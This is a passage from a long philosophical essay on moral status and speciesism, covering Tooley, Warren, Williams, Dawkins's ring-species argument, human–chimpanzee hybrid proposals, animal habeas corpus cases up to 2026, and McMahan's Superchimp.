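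Some people may prefer a more cautious claim, which Cushing calls terrestrial humanism. It holds that all humans, and only humans, are persons in the world as we know it. Imaginary aliens are not counterexamples to this claim, but its defenders still need to explain why it would be true. The obvious explanation is that only humans can reason and act morally, but that doesn't explain why humans who can do neither are persons.

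The alien example shows that being human is not necessary for full moral status, but it leaves open whether being human is sufficient. In many countries, people can become citizens by birth or by naturalisation, and birth is still enough for citizenship even though some citizens are naturalised. Similarly, someone who thinks species matters morally can hold that all humans have full moral status because they are human, and that intelligent aliens have it because they are persons.

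Comparing E.T. with an adult human cannot refute this view, because both already have the highest status and being human could not raise the adult's any further even if it did matter. A fairer test would compare a human who is not a person with an animal that has a similar mind, such as a newborn baby with a newborn kitten. Tooley thought that a difference in species was no more relevant in itself than a difference in race, so on his view anyone who protects only the baby must find some other difference between the two. But most people feel far more certain that the baby deserves protection than they do about any theory of why. The appeal to common moral judgement that supported E.T.'s status therefore favours the defender of species here, though that defender still has to explain how ancestry could give a being a status that nothing in its mind gives it.

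### Humans who do not count as persons

Tooley accepted that, on his theory, killing a newborn baby does not violate a right to life, because he thought a newborn has no more concept of a lasting self than a newborn kitten does. Until psychologists could establish when children acquire that concept, he suggested permitting infanticide for a period such as a week after birth. He was more troubled that some adult animals might already have it. In that case, he wrote, people were "murdering innocent persons" in their everyday treatment of animals.

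Warren's criteria exclude people who have permanently lost consciousness, people with the most severe cognitive disabilities, and newborns. In a 1982 postscript, she argued that killing a viable newborn was still almost never justified in the United States at that time. She thought babies were so nearly persons that killing one, like killing a dolphin or a chimpanzee, needed a very strong justification. She added that other families would be glad to adopt the baby, and that most people would rather pay taxes for its care than let someone kill it. But she denied that infanticide is murder, and thought it was not necessarily wrong in a society too poor to care for the baby without endangering existing persons, if no other society could help.

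Only the first of these reasons concerns the baby itself. The reasons about adoption and taxes protect the baby for the sake of other people, and would no longer apply if those people stopped caring. Most people believe that killing a baby wrongs the baby, whatever other people want.

Cushing examines several ways to protect such humans while still requiring persons to be capable of moral action. Appealing to potential may protect babies, but not people with permanent disabilities. Another proposal is to treat these humans as persons because experimenting on them would harden everyone's feelings towards other humans. Cushing answers that people have often lost all compassion for one group while keeping it for their own. The proposal also gives the victims no protection in their own right, and researchers could avoid the hardening by working in secret.

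He thinks it may be a mistake to require moral agency. A being clearly needs it to have duties, but not to have rights. Locke's definition of "man" as a rational being likewise settled only who has duties. If the ability to suffer is enough for rights, babies and most severely disabled people qualify, but so do many animals. Requiring a capacity that those animals lack will also exclude some humans. Some philosophers avoid this choice by basing each human's status on what is normal for humans, whatever the individual can do.

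### McGinn on biological luck

The philosopher Colin McGinn asked what humans would want if they were the weaker species. His essay "Apes, Humans, Aliens, Vampires and Robots" appeared in *The Great Ape Project*, a collection edited by Cavalieri and Singer (1993) to call for basic rights for chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans.

McGinn thinks social conscience begins when a child from a comfortable family learns that other children are starving and realises that only luck separates them. It usually doesn't extend to other species, because people assume that human dominance over other animals was inevitable, when it was also luck. He suggests that people half admit this when they watch horror films and science fiction. Aliens invade to destroy or enslave humans, who had been safe only because the aliens lived far away. Vampires treat humans as a herd, sometimes without malice, because their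 biology drives them to drink blood. In the *Terminator* films, a computer network becomes self-conscious, fears that humans will destroy it, and makes war on them. Audiences side with the human resistance and do not think that the attackers' greater strength justifies what they do. McGinn wants them to judge the human treatment of apes in the same way.

McGinn ends with an idea for a screenplay set a couple of million years from now. Humans have become sickly and neurotic, while apes have grown more intelligent and built a civilisation. Unscrupulous gorillas illegally sell humans for medical experiments, meat, pets and prostitution, and are trying to corrupt officials into legalising the trade. Other apes oppose them. McGinn thinks the humans would have a better case if they could say their ancestors had stopped exploiting apes before anyone could force them to.

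The argument from luck is a good answer to anyone who thinks that power over animals is a right to use them, but it does not show which animals have which rights. Humans are also lucky not to be mosquitoes, and few people infer that mosquitoes should have the same protection as apes. McGinn says that apes should have the rights that their intrinsic nature warrants, so he too needs to say which features matter, and then he faces the same difficulty over newborns as Tooley and Warren. The argument also does not show that it is wrong for people to favour their own side, since most people think they may put their family first even though nobody earns the family they are born into.

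### Williams and the benevolent aliens

The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended loyalty to one's own species in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He thought that humans matter more to humans, but not to the universe, which in his view has no point of view from which anything could be important or unimportant. For Williams, "it's a human being" is already a reason to help. When people hear that there are human beings in a burning building, they send all the help they can without first asking what those inside can think or do.

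Critics compare favouring humans to racism, but Williams saw a difference. When racists had to defend themselves, they made false claims about the intelligence or morals of black people, and rarely said that race was reason enough. People who favour humans usually offer no further reason of this sort. Williams admitted that this does not prove them innocent of prejudice.

He also asked why self-awareness and reasoning should matter morally if being human does not. If they matter because people value them, then being human should matter too, since people also value that. If they matter because the universe is better for containing self-aware beings, the argument relies on cosmic importance again. This is a difficulty for anyone who treats the list of capacities as obvious, but there is a reply that does not involve the universe. Self-awareness affects what a being can lose, because a being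 with plans for its future loses them when it dies, and also knowing its species would not tell us that it loses anything more.

If aliens try to eat us, Williams thought, it would be crazy to debate their rights, and we should defend ourselves. Films keep the choice easy by making hostile aliens slimy or metallic and friendly ones furry or cute. Cushing's students may have found E.T. easier to respect for this reason. Williams imagined kindly aliens whose faces seethe with what look like worms, and who want to live rather closely with us. Even if both species accepted the same moral principles, they might not be able to work out from these how to live together, and the best solution might be to sign a non-aggression pact and keep well apart.

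Williams's main case involves aliens who are reasonably good-looking, extremely benevolent, and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much pride in one's species, or too much cultural independence, makes a society unstable. They therefore propose to remove human prejudices painlessly, along with some of the peculiarities of human culture. Humans would divide into collaborators and resisters. The resisters, whom Williams compared to an ethnic group resisting assimilation, would call on people to defend humanity. They would be appealing to loyalty to one's species, an ethical idea that he thought people already use whenever they give humans special consideration. People seldom have to state this idea, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

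Williams then considered a harder case, in which the same wise and fair-minded aliens conclude that human prejudices are incurable and that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. People who accept only principles that any rational being could share might have to agree, and to dismiss their own reluctance as one more prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question left then seems to be "Which side are you on?"

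This is a serious problem for utilitarians, Williams's main target, if they would accept the end of humanity whenever it produced a better total. It is much less of a problem for someone who thinks that persons have rights. On Warren's view the humans are persons, so the aliens may not kill them to improve the universe, and a resister could say this without mentioning species. If the same aliens went instead to a planet of intelligent lizards, many humans would side with the lizards, which could not be loyalty to their own kind. Williams wrote that anyone who thought the only question was how *we* should treat *them* would have seriously underestimated the problem, but he never claimed that intelligent visitors would lack moral status.

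### Savulescu's criticism

The Oxford bioethicist Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in 2010, denying that racism works differently from a preference for humans. He argued that racists could treat race as a basic reason and offer no excuses, and that people who favour humans could offer bad excuses, such as the claim that only humans have souls. Grau quotes this reply in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) and answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work in practice, not how they must work. That is a fair reading, but it leaves the difference with little moral force, because a racist who gave up the false claims and said only that his own race mattered more to him would still be doing wrong.

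Savulescu also thought species an arbitrary basis for moral status, because being human is only a matter of chromosomes or the ability to interbreed. He imagined people discovering that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon. He thought few would probably care, and concluded that species was never what mattered to them. Grau replies that Williams had in mind the everyday idea of a human being, which is much older than genetics and would include the silicon people. According to Grau, Patrone also denies in *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (2013) that Williams was using a simple biological concept.

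This reply answers the charge that Williams cared about chromosomes, but it changes the view, because the silicon people would not be *Homo sapiens* if they had a separate origin. Anyone who counts them as human is no longer tying moral status to a biological species. The everyday idea of a human is not obviously a safer guide either, since in Locke's day it led people to hesitate over baptising a baby because of the shape of its face.

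Both sides appeal to what people do. Savulescu points out that doctors withdraw feeding tubes from permanently unconscious patients, and takes this as a sign that people value the capacities of a person more than human life as such. Grau doubts that this shows that nobody values the patient's life. He adds that people do not eat their dead, who have no capacities at all. But people may bury a pet they loved, and respect for the dead does not show that a dead body has a right to life.

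They also disagree about whether an impartial observer could guide ethics. Williams had argued that anyone who took in all the world's suffering at once would want to destroy the planet. Savulescu and Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, objected that he had left out the world's happiness. Grau thinks no sane person could bear so much suffering, however much joy came with it. He is probably right about human feelings, but a judge can weigh two people's interests fairly without feeling all their pain.

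Savulescu later looked for a better defence of loyalty to humanity in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016), which compares it with loyalty to family. If a man on a pier can save either two drowning strangers or his brother, most people think he may save his brother. He could not justify saving one person instead of two because the one was of his own race or sex. Anyone using this defence must therefore show that the bond between all humans is more like a family tie than a racial one. Even then, it would justify less than many people want. The man may save his brother first, but he may not drown the strangers for his brother's benefit. Loyalty to humanity might likewise allow someone to rescue a human before an equally intelligent alien, but it would not allow anyone to kill the alien for food or experiment on it.

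## Ring species, ape–human intermediates and the courts, from 1993

People can be loyal to humanity only if they can tell who is human. At present they can, because no living animal is intermediate between humans and chimpanzees. In *Gaps in the Mind*, published in 1993 in *The Great Ape Project*, the British biologist Richard Dawkins argued that this gap is an accident and that people have built much of their morality on it. McGinn's essay on luck appeared in the same collection.

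Dawkins begins with an imaginary letter from someone who objects to a charity for gorillas while African children are suffering. Most people would find the letter reasonable, but if the writer had put aardvarks before gorillas, everyone would ask what was so special about aardvarks. Dawkins thinks the same question about humans very probably has a good answer, but he complains that most people never notice the question.

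He blames what he calls the discontinuous mind, the habit of sorting things that vary by degrees into separate boxes. Someone who knows that a woman is five feet nine learns nothing more from a ruling on whether she is tall. Yet South African courts spent years ruling on whether people of mixed parentage were white, black or coloured. His argument about apes goes roughly like this:

1. Species look separate because the intermediates between them have died. Where intermediates survive, one species can shade into another.
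2. An unbroken chain of mothers and daughters links every living human to every living chimpanzee.
3. It is luck that the intermediates in this chain are dead.
4. If enough of them had survived, people could not have kept a sharp moral line between humans and other apes.
5. The line therefore depends on an accident, and nobody should treat it as fixed.

### Gulls, warblers and salamanders

Dawkins supported the first step with *ring species*. A ring species is a chain of populations that curves around an obstacle until its ends meet. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but the two at the ends do not. His example was the herring gull and the lesser black-backed gull, which are plainly different species in Britain. He wrote that someone who followed the herring gulls west through North America and Siberia and back to Europe would see them gradually turn into lesser black-backed gulls.

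The gulls were the classic example of a ring species at the time, but geneticists have since shown that they are not one. The biologist Ernst Mayr had proposed that gulls spread around the Arctic from the region of the Aral and Caspian Seas until North American birds crossed the Atlantic and met their distant relatives in Europe. In *Introgressive hybridization and the evolutionary history of the herring gull complex*, Sternkopf, Liebers-Helbig and colleagues (2010) describe their group's earlier finding that the gulls came from two ancient populations, one of them in the Atlantic, and that American herring gulls never invaded Europe. The two British species live side by side because two separate lines met again after diverging, not because the ends of one chain overlap. The 2010 study compared DNA from 369 gulls and found that several species had probably also exchanged genes.

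The greenish warbler, a small songbird that breeds around the Tibetan Plateau, is a better example. In *The Distribution and Dispersal of Large Haploblocks in a Superspecies*, Irwin, Bensch and colleagues (2025) examined more than a million positions in the genomes of 257 greenish warblers. The western and eastern forms meet in Siberia but rarely interbreed. Only one of 93 birds from the area where they meet had a hybrid parent. Further south, the populations change step by step from one form into the other, although their range has a gap in China.

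The other good example is the ensatina, a salamander of western North America. Dasgupta (2019), in *Super variable California salamander is ‘an evolutionist’s dream’*, describes it as one of only two species that broadly fit the idea of a ring species. Biologists think its ancestors spread south around California's dry Central Valley in two lines, one along the coast and one along the Sierra Nevada, and met again in southern California (*Asymmetric reproductive isolation between terminal forms of the salamander ring species*). *Predictors for reproductive isolation in a ring species complex* reports that the ring is almost complete and that the end forms rarely hybridize.

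Neither ring is perfect. *A Spatial Framework for Understanding Population Structure and Admixture* mentions a proposal to call the greenish warbler a "broken" ring species, because its populations probably lost contact at times. Irwin and colleagues accept that all recognised ring species show signs of such breaks. These breaks matter to biologists asking whether one species can split into two without any period of separation. Dawkins needs only the weaker claim that living intermediates can connect two forms that do not interbreed, and the warblers are enough to support it.

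Ring species also reveal a logical problem with defining species by interbreeding. If A and B belong to the same species, and B and C do too, then A and C must belong to the same species. But A may be able to breed with B, and B with C, even though A cannot breed with C. Moral equality works like species membership: if A is B's equal and B is C's, then A is C's. So the ability to interbreed can't be what makes two beings moral equals.

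### The chain of mothers

For the second step, Dawkins asks the reader to stand on the coast of Somalia and hold her mother's hand. Her mother holds the grandmother's hand, and the line continues inland in the same way, with a yard for each person. In under 300 miles, it reaches the most recent ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees. This ancestor holds a second daughter's hand in her other hand, and that daughter's line runs back to the coast, ending with a living chimpanzee facing the reader. Along both lines, every daughter would look about as much like her mother as daughters always do.

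Dawkins allowed for about half a million generations in five to seven million years, or one every ten to fourteen years, which is probably too fast. The biologist Jerry Coyne puts the split at about 6.5 million years ago in *David Barash urges scientists to make human-chimp hybrids* (2018), a post on his website, Why Evolution Is True. At 25 years per generation, each side would have 260,000 mothers (6,500,000 ÷ 25), in a line about 148 miles long. At one mother per second, looking at everyone between the reader and the shared ancestor would take three days without sleep. The oldest fossils usually classed as *Homo sapiens* are about 300,000 years old, so the reader would reach their generation after some 12,000 mothers, or a little over three hours.

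If full moral status began exactly where the species does, and mother number 12,000 were the first human, she would have strong protection against being killed and her own mother, number 12,001, would not. Moving the line to another pair would not help, because the mother and daughter in every pair are just as alike.

Moral status might instead fade by degrees. As an illustration, if the reader has a status of 1 and the shared ancestor 0.5, an even decline over the 260,000 steps between them would give each mother about 0.000002 less than her daughter, and the earliest *Homo sapiens* about 0.98. With a sharp cut-off, one of those steps would account for the whole difference of 0.5.

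The gradual version is much easier to believe about mothers and daughters, but it creates a problem for human equality. Living people differ considerably in how well they reason and plan, so if status keeps rising with such capacities, some people alive today count for more than others. One could avoid this by holding that status stops rising once a being's capacities are good enough, and that nearly all humans have passed that point. The point would be blurred, but this would matter little because nobody's status would jump there. Humans with the most severe cognitive disabilities would still fall below it, so this view has the same difficulty as Tooley's and Warren's.

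Dawkins was sympathetic to the idea that being human is a matter of degree. He wrote that a fetus can be half human or a hundredth human, depending on which human characteristics one has in mind. But he thought it too early to propose a morality of degrees while lawyers and theologians still insisted on yes-or-no answers. He supported rights for great apes, though he admitted that this would only move the gap between beings with rights and those without.

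### The argument from vagueness

The chain gives readers only weak grounds to conclude that being human cannot matter morally. Nobody can say which mother was the first human, just as nobody can say exactly when a person falling asleep loses consciousness, but a blurred boundary can still matter, as the one between killing and letting die does.

The argument also proves too much. It relies on the rule that if a daughter has full moral status, so does her mother, because the difference between them is too small to matter. Applying this rule 260,000 times gives the shared ancestor full moral status, and another 260,000 applications down the other side give it to chimpanzees. In a later piece for Edge, a website that publishes scientists' essays, Dawkins pointed out that similar chains connect humans to warthogs, kangaroos and catfish. The rule would therefore give catfish full moral status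 too. Someone could also start by assuming that a catfish lacks full moral status and work back along the chain to conclude that no human has it.

Vagueness is a bigger problem for an all-or-nothing right. Most people accept an arbitrary voting age because every child will reach it and waiting does little harm. Mother number 12,001 would never reach the line, so she would never gain the right not to be killed. Some philosophers think that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. If so, there was a first human, but being the first would still be a poor reason to protect her and not her mother.

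### The argument from contingency

A better argument starts from Dawkins's third step, that the intermediates are dead by "sheer luck". He imagined that a few types had survived, enough to connect humans and chimpanzees through a series of matings. He thought that even one living *Australopithecus*, an early hominin, would make existing ethics collapse. This is a prediction about how people would behave, and it may well be wrong, because American slaveholders fathered children with enslaved women and still kept those children as slaves.

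The moral version of the argument does not depend on how people would react. A chimpanzee in a zoo today would have the same mind, and the same things could happen to her, in a world where all the intermediates between chimpanzees and humans had survived. But in that world she and her keeper would be at opposite ends of a ring, and a biologist who defines species by gene flow could count them as one species. If belonging to our species is what gives a being full moral status, she lacks that status in our world only because the intermediates are extinct. It is very hard to believe that their extinction could remove her protection against being killed.

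Extinction also affects how we count species in more familiar cases. In *Apes and the Idea of Kindred*, an essay in the same collection, Clark points out that if all other dogs disappeared, wolfhounds and chihuahuas would hardly look like members of one species. Nobody would think a chihuahua had changed in any way that mattered.

Someone who thinks species membership matters morally could choose a species concept that does not depend on which animals survive. On a concept based on distinctive traits, for example, chimpanzees might be a separate species even if every intermediate were alive. This answers the zoo example, but the defender still needs a moral reason for choosing that concept, and wanting to exclude chimpanzees is not one. The concept may also fail in other cases. Clark notes that when a species splits in two, biologists usually give both branches new names, even if one of them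 has not changed. Whether an ancestor counts as a member of a living species can then depend on whether anyone has found the other branch.

Someone could also reply that moral claims often depend on who else is alive. An orphan, for example, may have a claim to her aunt's care that she did not have while her parents were living. But that is a claim on one person, and killing the orphan would have been just as wrong while her parents were alive. Kinship also stays the same, since a chimpanzee is equally closely related to us whether the animals in between are living or dead.

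The most plausible reply defends the species line as a practical rule. Courts and police need rules that are easy to apply, and "protect every human" is one while there are no intermediates. If some had survived, societies would have needed a different rule. Practicality is a good reason to protect all humans, but not to exclude chimpanzees, which are also easy to recognise. A rule that protected both species would be just as practical.

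The argument from contingency therefore succeeds against anyone who relies on the gap itself. It doesn't show how high a chimpanzee's moral status is, which depends on what chimpanzees are like. Dawkins largely accepted this. He imagined a moral philosopher objecting that there must be better reasons than kinship for treating people better than cows, such as that cows do not know what will happen to them. The philosopher could add that octopuses might easily have evolved minds like ours, and that their evolutionary distance from us would not then matter. Dawkins replied that he emphasised kinship because most people's actual attitudes depend on species.

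### Proposals to make a hybrid

Ivanov tried to breed a human–ape hybrid in the 1920s. In 1993 Dawkins predicted that a successful hybrid would cause uproar among bishops, lawyers and politicians. His later piece for Edge lists four developments that would "change everything": the discovery of living early hominins, a human–chimpanzee hybrid, a chimera with about equal numbers of human and chimpanzee cells, and an ancestor reconstructed from the human and chimpanzee genomes. He wrote that he would have to think further before hoping for any of them, though he enjoyed it when people had to question long-held assumptions.

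The psychologist David Barash proposed making a human-chimpanzee hybrid in Nautilus' *It’s Time to Make Human-Chimp Hybrids*. He argued that people mistreat animals largely because they believe that God created humans separately and gave only them souls. The evidence for evolution already refutes this belief, but believers can ignore fossils and genes. Barash thought they would find it much harder to ignore a living creature that was neither human nor chimpanzee, so he considered making one ethical even if it had no medical use. He admitted that the creature might be miserable because it belonged nowhere, though it might also be perfectly happy, writing poems while it swung from a branch. Even if it were miserable, he thought it arguable that the lesson would be worth "the sacrifice paid by a few unfortunates".

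Barash did not say whether he wanted a hybrid or a chimera, though he expected a laboratory to produce a chimera first. A chimera would suit his purpose less well because each of its cells would be either human or chimpanzee, so someone who believed in a sharp boundary could call it two animals joined together.

Coyne agrees with Barash about evolution and thinks chimpanzees should have many of the rights humans have, but he called the proposal a terrible idea. An embryo would probably not develop, and if it did, nobody could predict how badly deformed the animal might be. He also wrote on Why Evolution Is True that a hybrid would certainly be sterile, because humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes and chimpanzees have 24. A reader pointed out that the human number arose when two chromosomes fused, and that the first carriers must have been able to breed. Coyne agreed that some such carriers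 are fertile, but thought later genetic changes might still make a hybrid sterile. Sterility would hardly affect Barash's plan, since Dawkins thought even a sterile hybrid would shock people. Coyne's more serious objection is that a hybrid would not persuade its intended audience, because anyone who can dismiss the skeleton of *Australopithecus afarensis* can find a way to dismiss a hybrid.

Others expected the hybrids to suffer. A writer for UnHerd, an opinion website, pointed out how people already treat those they consider "sub-human". Clark had opposed the experiment in 1993, mostly because he thought the offspring would probably end up as laboratory material. Barash admitted that knowing how similar chimpanzees are to humans has not stopped people from hunting, caging and eating animals.

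Taylor, in *Of Humanzees and French Fries*, doubts that Barash is arguing against the right view. Many people now defend the use of animals by saying that humans are animals too and that animals eat one another, rather than by saying that humans are different from them. The French philosopher Dominique Lestel even accuses ethical vegetarians of thinking that they are above nature. A hybrid would not undermine this kind of argument.

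Barash's plan also has a moral problem that does not depend on how anyone reacts. If the hybrid had the mind of a person, creating it to win an argument would use it much as Templemore uses his son in Vercors's novel. Otherwise, the hybrid would show that the biological boundary is blurred, which biologists already know, but little about who has rights.

### The Great Ape Project

The 1993 collection also started a political campaign. All its contributors signed a declaration calling for chimpanzees, gorillas and orang-utans to join humans in a "community of equals", whose members would have rights to life, liberty and protection from severe pain. Cavalieri looks back in *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project* on the arguments she and her co-editor, Peter Singer, gathered.

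Some were about kinship. The contributors said that humans and chimpanzees share 98.4 per cent of their DNA, and the scientist Jared Diamond proposed putting chimpanzees in the genus *Homo*. Cavalieri accepts that such facts have no direct ethical implications, though she thinks they help to remove the old idea of a sharp separation. That seems right, since renaming the chimpanzee *Homo troglodytes* would not change what it can feel or understand.

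The arguments from similarity are more relevant. Great apes can recognise themselves in mirrors, and they carry hay for warmth to places they know are cold, which suggests they think about their own future. Chantek, an orang-utan who had learned sign language, once stole an eraser, pretended to swallow it, and made the signs for eating food. His keepers later found it in his bedroom, where he usually hid things. Many of these stories come from people who worked closely with the animals and may have read too much into their behaviour, and Cavalieri acknowledges that they caused fierce debate. But an ape can have an interest in staying alive or out of a small cage without understanding grammar. On Tooley's theory, it needs a concept of itself as lasting through time, and planning ahead is at least some evidence of that.

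### Tommy and Kiko

Supporters of ape rights eventually took the argument to court, using *habeas corpus*, a procedure in which a judge orders whoever is holding a prisoner to justify the detention. In 2013 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American organisation founded by the lawyer Steven Wise, began to use it to try to move Tommy and Kiko, two captive chimpanzees in New York State, to a sanctuary. An English court had set a precedent of a kind in 1772, when it used habeas corpus to free James Somerset, an enslaved man.

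In 2014 New York appeal judges ruled that chimpanzees could not have legal rights because they could not bear legal duties. A second attempt to win those rights failed there in 2017. Hajela's *Appeals court says chimpanzees don’t have rights of people* reports that the judges called Wise's aim "laudable" but found no precedent for it.

Seventeen philosophers then submitted a brief in support of the chimpanzees. Syd Johnson, one of them, summarises it in The Hastings Center's *Chimpanzees*. The brief challenges three grounds that courts had used to decide who is a person: species, the social contract and membership of the human community.

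The philosophers argued against relying on species because its boundaries are fuzzy and because anyone who thinks the human species is special has to name the feature that makes it so. That feature, rather than species, is then what matters morally, and if it is something like rationality, it will also exclude many vulnerable humans. The point about fuzziness adds little, for the same reasons that the argument from vagueness is weak. The rest is more convincing, although it will not persuade someone who, like Williams, thinks that "it's a human being" is reason enough.

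The social contract is the idea that people accept duties to society in return for its protection. The philosophers replied that only someone who is already a person can make a contract, so the contract cannot be what creates persons. Babies and some people with cognitive disabilities cannot take on duties, yet they have rights. Judges had tried to include these humans as members of the human community. If membership means being human, it is the species criterion again. If it means living among people in relationships of trust and dependence, Tommy and Kiko qualify, because humans raised them and used them as film actors. But this would have a strange result, because a chimpanzee whom hunters had captured and sold could gain rights its wild relatives lacked by living with people.

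The philosophers concluded that autonomy is sufficient but not necessary for personhood. In *Merely Human*, Watts (2019) gives a Christian reply, arguing that biologists revise their classifications to describe real differences, so the revisions do not make species arbitrary. He also borrows the philosopher Christopher Kaczor's argument that autonomy is no less arbitrary than human dignity, because people have different degrees of autonomy and sometimes lose it without losing their value. This is a reasonable criticism of making autonomy the only basis of rights. The brief does not do that, but it does leave open how much autonomy is enough.

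Watts also thinks that if chimpanzees were our moral equals, people would have to punish them for killing one another. But babies have rights even though nobody punishes them for hitting people. It is harder to dismiss his practical worry that a lawyer who speaks for an animal can attribute almost any wish to it, and the animal cannot object.

In 2018 New York's highest court declined to hear the chimpanzees' appeal. One of its judges, Eugene Fahey, agreed with the decision but wrote that a chimpanzee, even if arguably not a person, is certainly not just a thing.

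### Rulings from 2016 to 2026

An Argentine judge had already avoided the choice between classing apes as persons and classing them as things. In 2016 a court in Mendoza granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. The judge described apes as sentient beings with rights, including the right to live in an environment suited to their species, but said this did not mean giving them the rights of humans. On this approach, Cecilia's species affects what she needs, but she does not have to be human to have rights. In 2014 another Argentine court had called Sandra, an orang-utan in Buenos Aires, a non-human subject of rights.

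American courts have not followed. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled against Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. National Geographic's *Happy the elephant is not a person, New York’s highest court rules* reports that the judges did not dispute how impressive elephants are, but held that habeas corpus applies only to human beings. In January 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court ruled 6–0 against five elephants at a zoo in Colorado Springs. According to ABA Journal's *Animal Law*, the court held that an elephant is not a person and so has no standing, the legal right to bring a case. The court added that its decision had nothing to do with the judges' regard for elephants.

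When the cases moved from chimpanzees to elephants, the argument changed, and the elephants' lawyers had to rely on what elephants can think and feel. Elephants are only distant relatives of humans, so Dawkins's chain of mothers gives them no better claim than it gives many other mammals.

Michigan's Court of Appeals gave the fullest reasons in October 2025, when it ruled against seven chimpanzees at a private zoo. It relied on the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who held that God had given humans dominion over animals, and on the idea that a person must be able to give up some liberty in return for the law's protection. It also reasoned that an exception for intelligent animals would have "no natural stopping point", as quoted in the law firm Duane Morris's blog post *Nonhuman Rights Project Loses Another “Personhood” Case*.

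This is another argument from vagueness, used this time to defend the species boundary: intelligence varies by degrees, so the law should draw its line around humans. But the human species has no natural boundary either if its ancestors count, and it seems to have one only because the intermediates are dead. The court's worry about where to stop is still fair for judges, who also have to decide the next case, but legislators could address it by naming the protected species.

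On 17 July 2026 the Michigan Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v DeYoung Family Zoo, LLC* (2026). The majority said only that it was not persuaded to review the case, and gave no view on whether chimpanzees are persons. Justice Elizabeth Welch dissented. She doubted that Blackstone's reading of Genesis was a sound basis for modern law, and pointed out that a test based on accepting duties would deny habeas corpus to humans too young or too ill to make decisions. She also retold the story of Bruno, a chimpanzee who had learned sign language in a laboratory and who signed "key out" when a researcher asked his name. Welch said the court should have considered whether the law ought to change, but did not say that chimpanzees should win.

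In Pennsylvania, a habeas corpus case for five elephants from the Pittsburgh Zoo at first seemed to be going better. Holt (2026), in *Judge Issues Pennsylvania’s First Habeas Corpus Order for Nonhuman Animals*, announced for the Nonhuman Rights Project that Judge Mary McGinley had set a hearing for January. McGinley dismissed the case in February, and an appeal court adopted her reasons as its own on 5 October 2026. Kunselman (2026), in *Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v. Zoological Society of Pittsburgh*, wrote for the court that "Chattels have no right to the Great Writ", meaning that movable property has no right to habeas corpus.

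McGinley relied on the wording of Pennsylvania's habeas corpus law, which covers "any person". Another statute defines "person" to include companies, trusts and natural persons, and dictionaries define a natural person as a human being. She called the elephants remarkable and left any change to the legislature. This is a sensible reading of the statute, but it does not address what people owe elephants. It would also be little help with one of Barash's hybrids, because the dictionary definition leaves unclear whether a half-human counts as a human being.

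The Hawaii Supreme Court heard a similar case on 9 November 2026. Angarone (2026), in *Hawaiʻi Supreme Court Weighs Who Should Be Freed From Captivity*, reports that Mari and Vaigai, elephants aged 51 and 41, live in a 1.5-acre enclosure at the Honolulu Zoo. A lower court had dismissed their case in 2024, and their lawyer asked the justices to allow a hearing on whether the elephants can go free. Fahey, the former New York judge, supported them in *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Honorable Eugene M. Fahey* (2026). The court had not yet ruled when Ladao (2026) reported on the hearing that week in *The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court to decide on the rights of elephants*.

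## Superchimps and the view that status follows one's kind, from 2002

Judges who refused rights to chimpanzees still protected babies and severely disabled people because they were members of the human community. Several philosophers have tried to turn this idea into a theory by looking for a fact that could matter morally and is true of all or nearly all humans, whatever their abilities.

Moral individualists think the search is a mistake, because a being's status should depend on its own features. Jeff McMahan, one of the most prominent moral individualists, tested the idea that species matters with an imaginary animal called the Superchimp, which his book *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) made famous.

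### Kinds, genes and possibilities

On a *kind-based account*, a being has full moral status if normal members of its species are persons. Humans normally grow up able to reason and plan, so a baby has full moral status, and so does an adult who will never do either. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022) cites the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and John Finnis, among others, for this idea. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer (2016) says the view is common in natural law ethics, a tradition that derives morality from human nature. He does not class it as speciesism, and it would protect a disabled alien as well as a disabled human if normal members of the alien's species were persons.

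Setiya (2019), in *Humanism*, argues that human beings have rights against us that other animals lack, that people born with severe cognitive disabilities have equal worth, and that being human is itself ethically relevant.

The philosopher S. Matthew Liao (2010), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, proposed that an individual has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that would normally build a being able to act on moral reasons. The genes must be active and work together in the organism. The individual does not have to be a moral agent, have any prospect of becoming one, or belong to a species of moral agents. Nearly all humans meet this condition, including embryos and probably most babies with anencephaly, who develop without the upper parts of the brain.

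Kagan (2015), in *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, suggested *modal personism*. A modal person is a being that is not a person but could have been one. On this view, persons' interests count most, and a modal person's interests count for more than those of an animal with a similar mind that could never have been a person. Kagan had in mind adults with severe cognitive disabilities who would have become persons if their early development had gone normally, whereas a pig does not become a person even when it develops normally. Kagan was not confident that anyone could defend the view adequately, but he thought it worth considering.

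### The Superchimp's misfortune

McMahan first described the Superchimp in *Cognitive Disability, Misfortune, and Justice* (McMahan, 1996), where he asked why people think that a human born with the mental capacities of a dog is badly off, when nobody pities a dog for having them. The two may have the same level of well-being, so the difference must lie in what he called *fortune*, which is how well a life is going compared with some standard.

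Most people seem to judge how fortunate a being is by the standard of its species. McMahan called this view the Species Norm Account. It holds that a being is unfortunate if its well-being is far below the higher levels that its species' characteristic mental capacities make possible. A human with the life of a contented dog would be doing very badly for a human, even though the dog is doing well for a dog.

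McMahan thought babies with anencephaly were already a counterexample to the view that how well off a being is depends on the norm for its species. They fall further short of the human norm than anyone else, yet without consciousness they can no more be badly off than a plant can. Since the view could be restricted to beings capable of well-being, he offered another case. Scientists engineer a chimpanzee with the intelligence and emotions of a normal ten-year-old child. After some years, brain damage reduces this Superchimp's mind to that of an ordinary chimpanzee, and it lives on contentedly among other chimpanzees. By the norm for its species, nothing is wrong with it. But if a ten-year-old child suffered the same decline, everyone would think the child was in a terrible state. McMahan found it arbitrary to pity the child but not the Superchimp.

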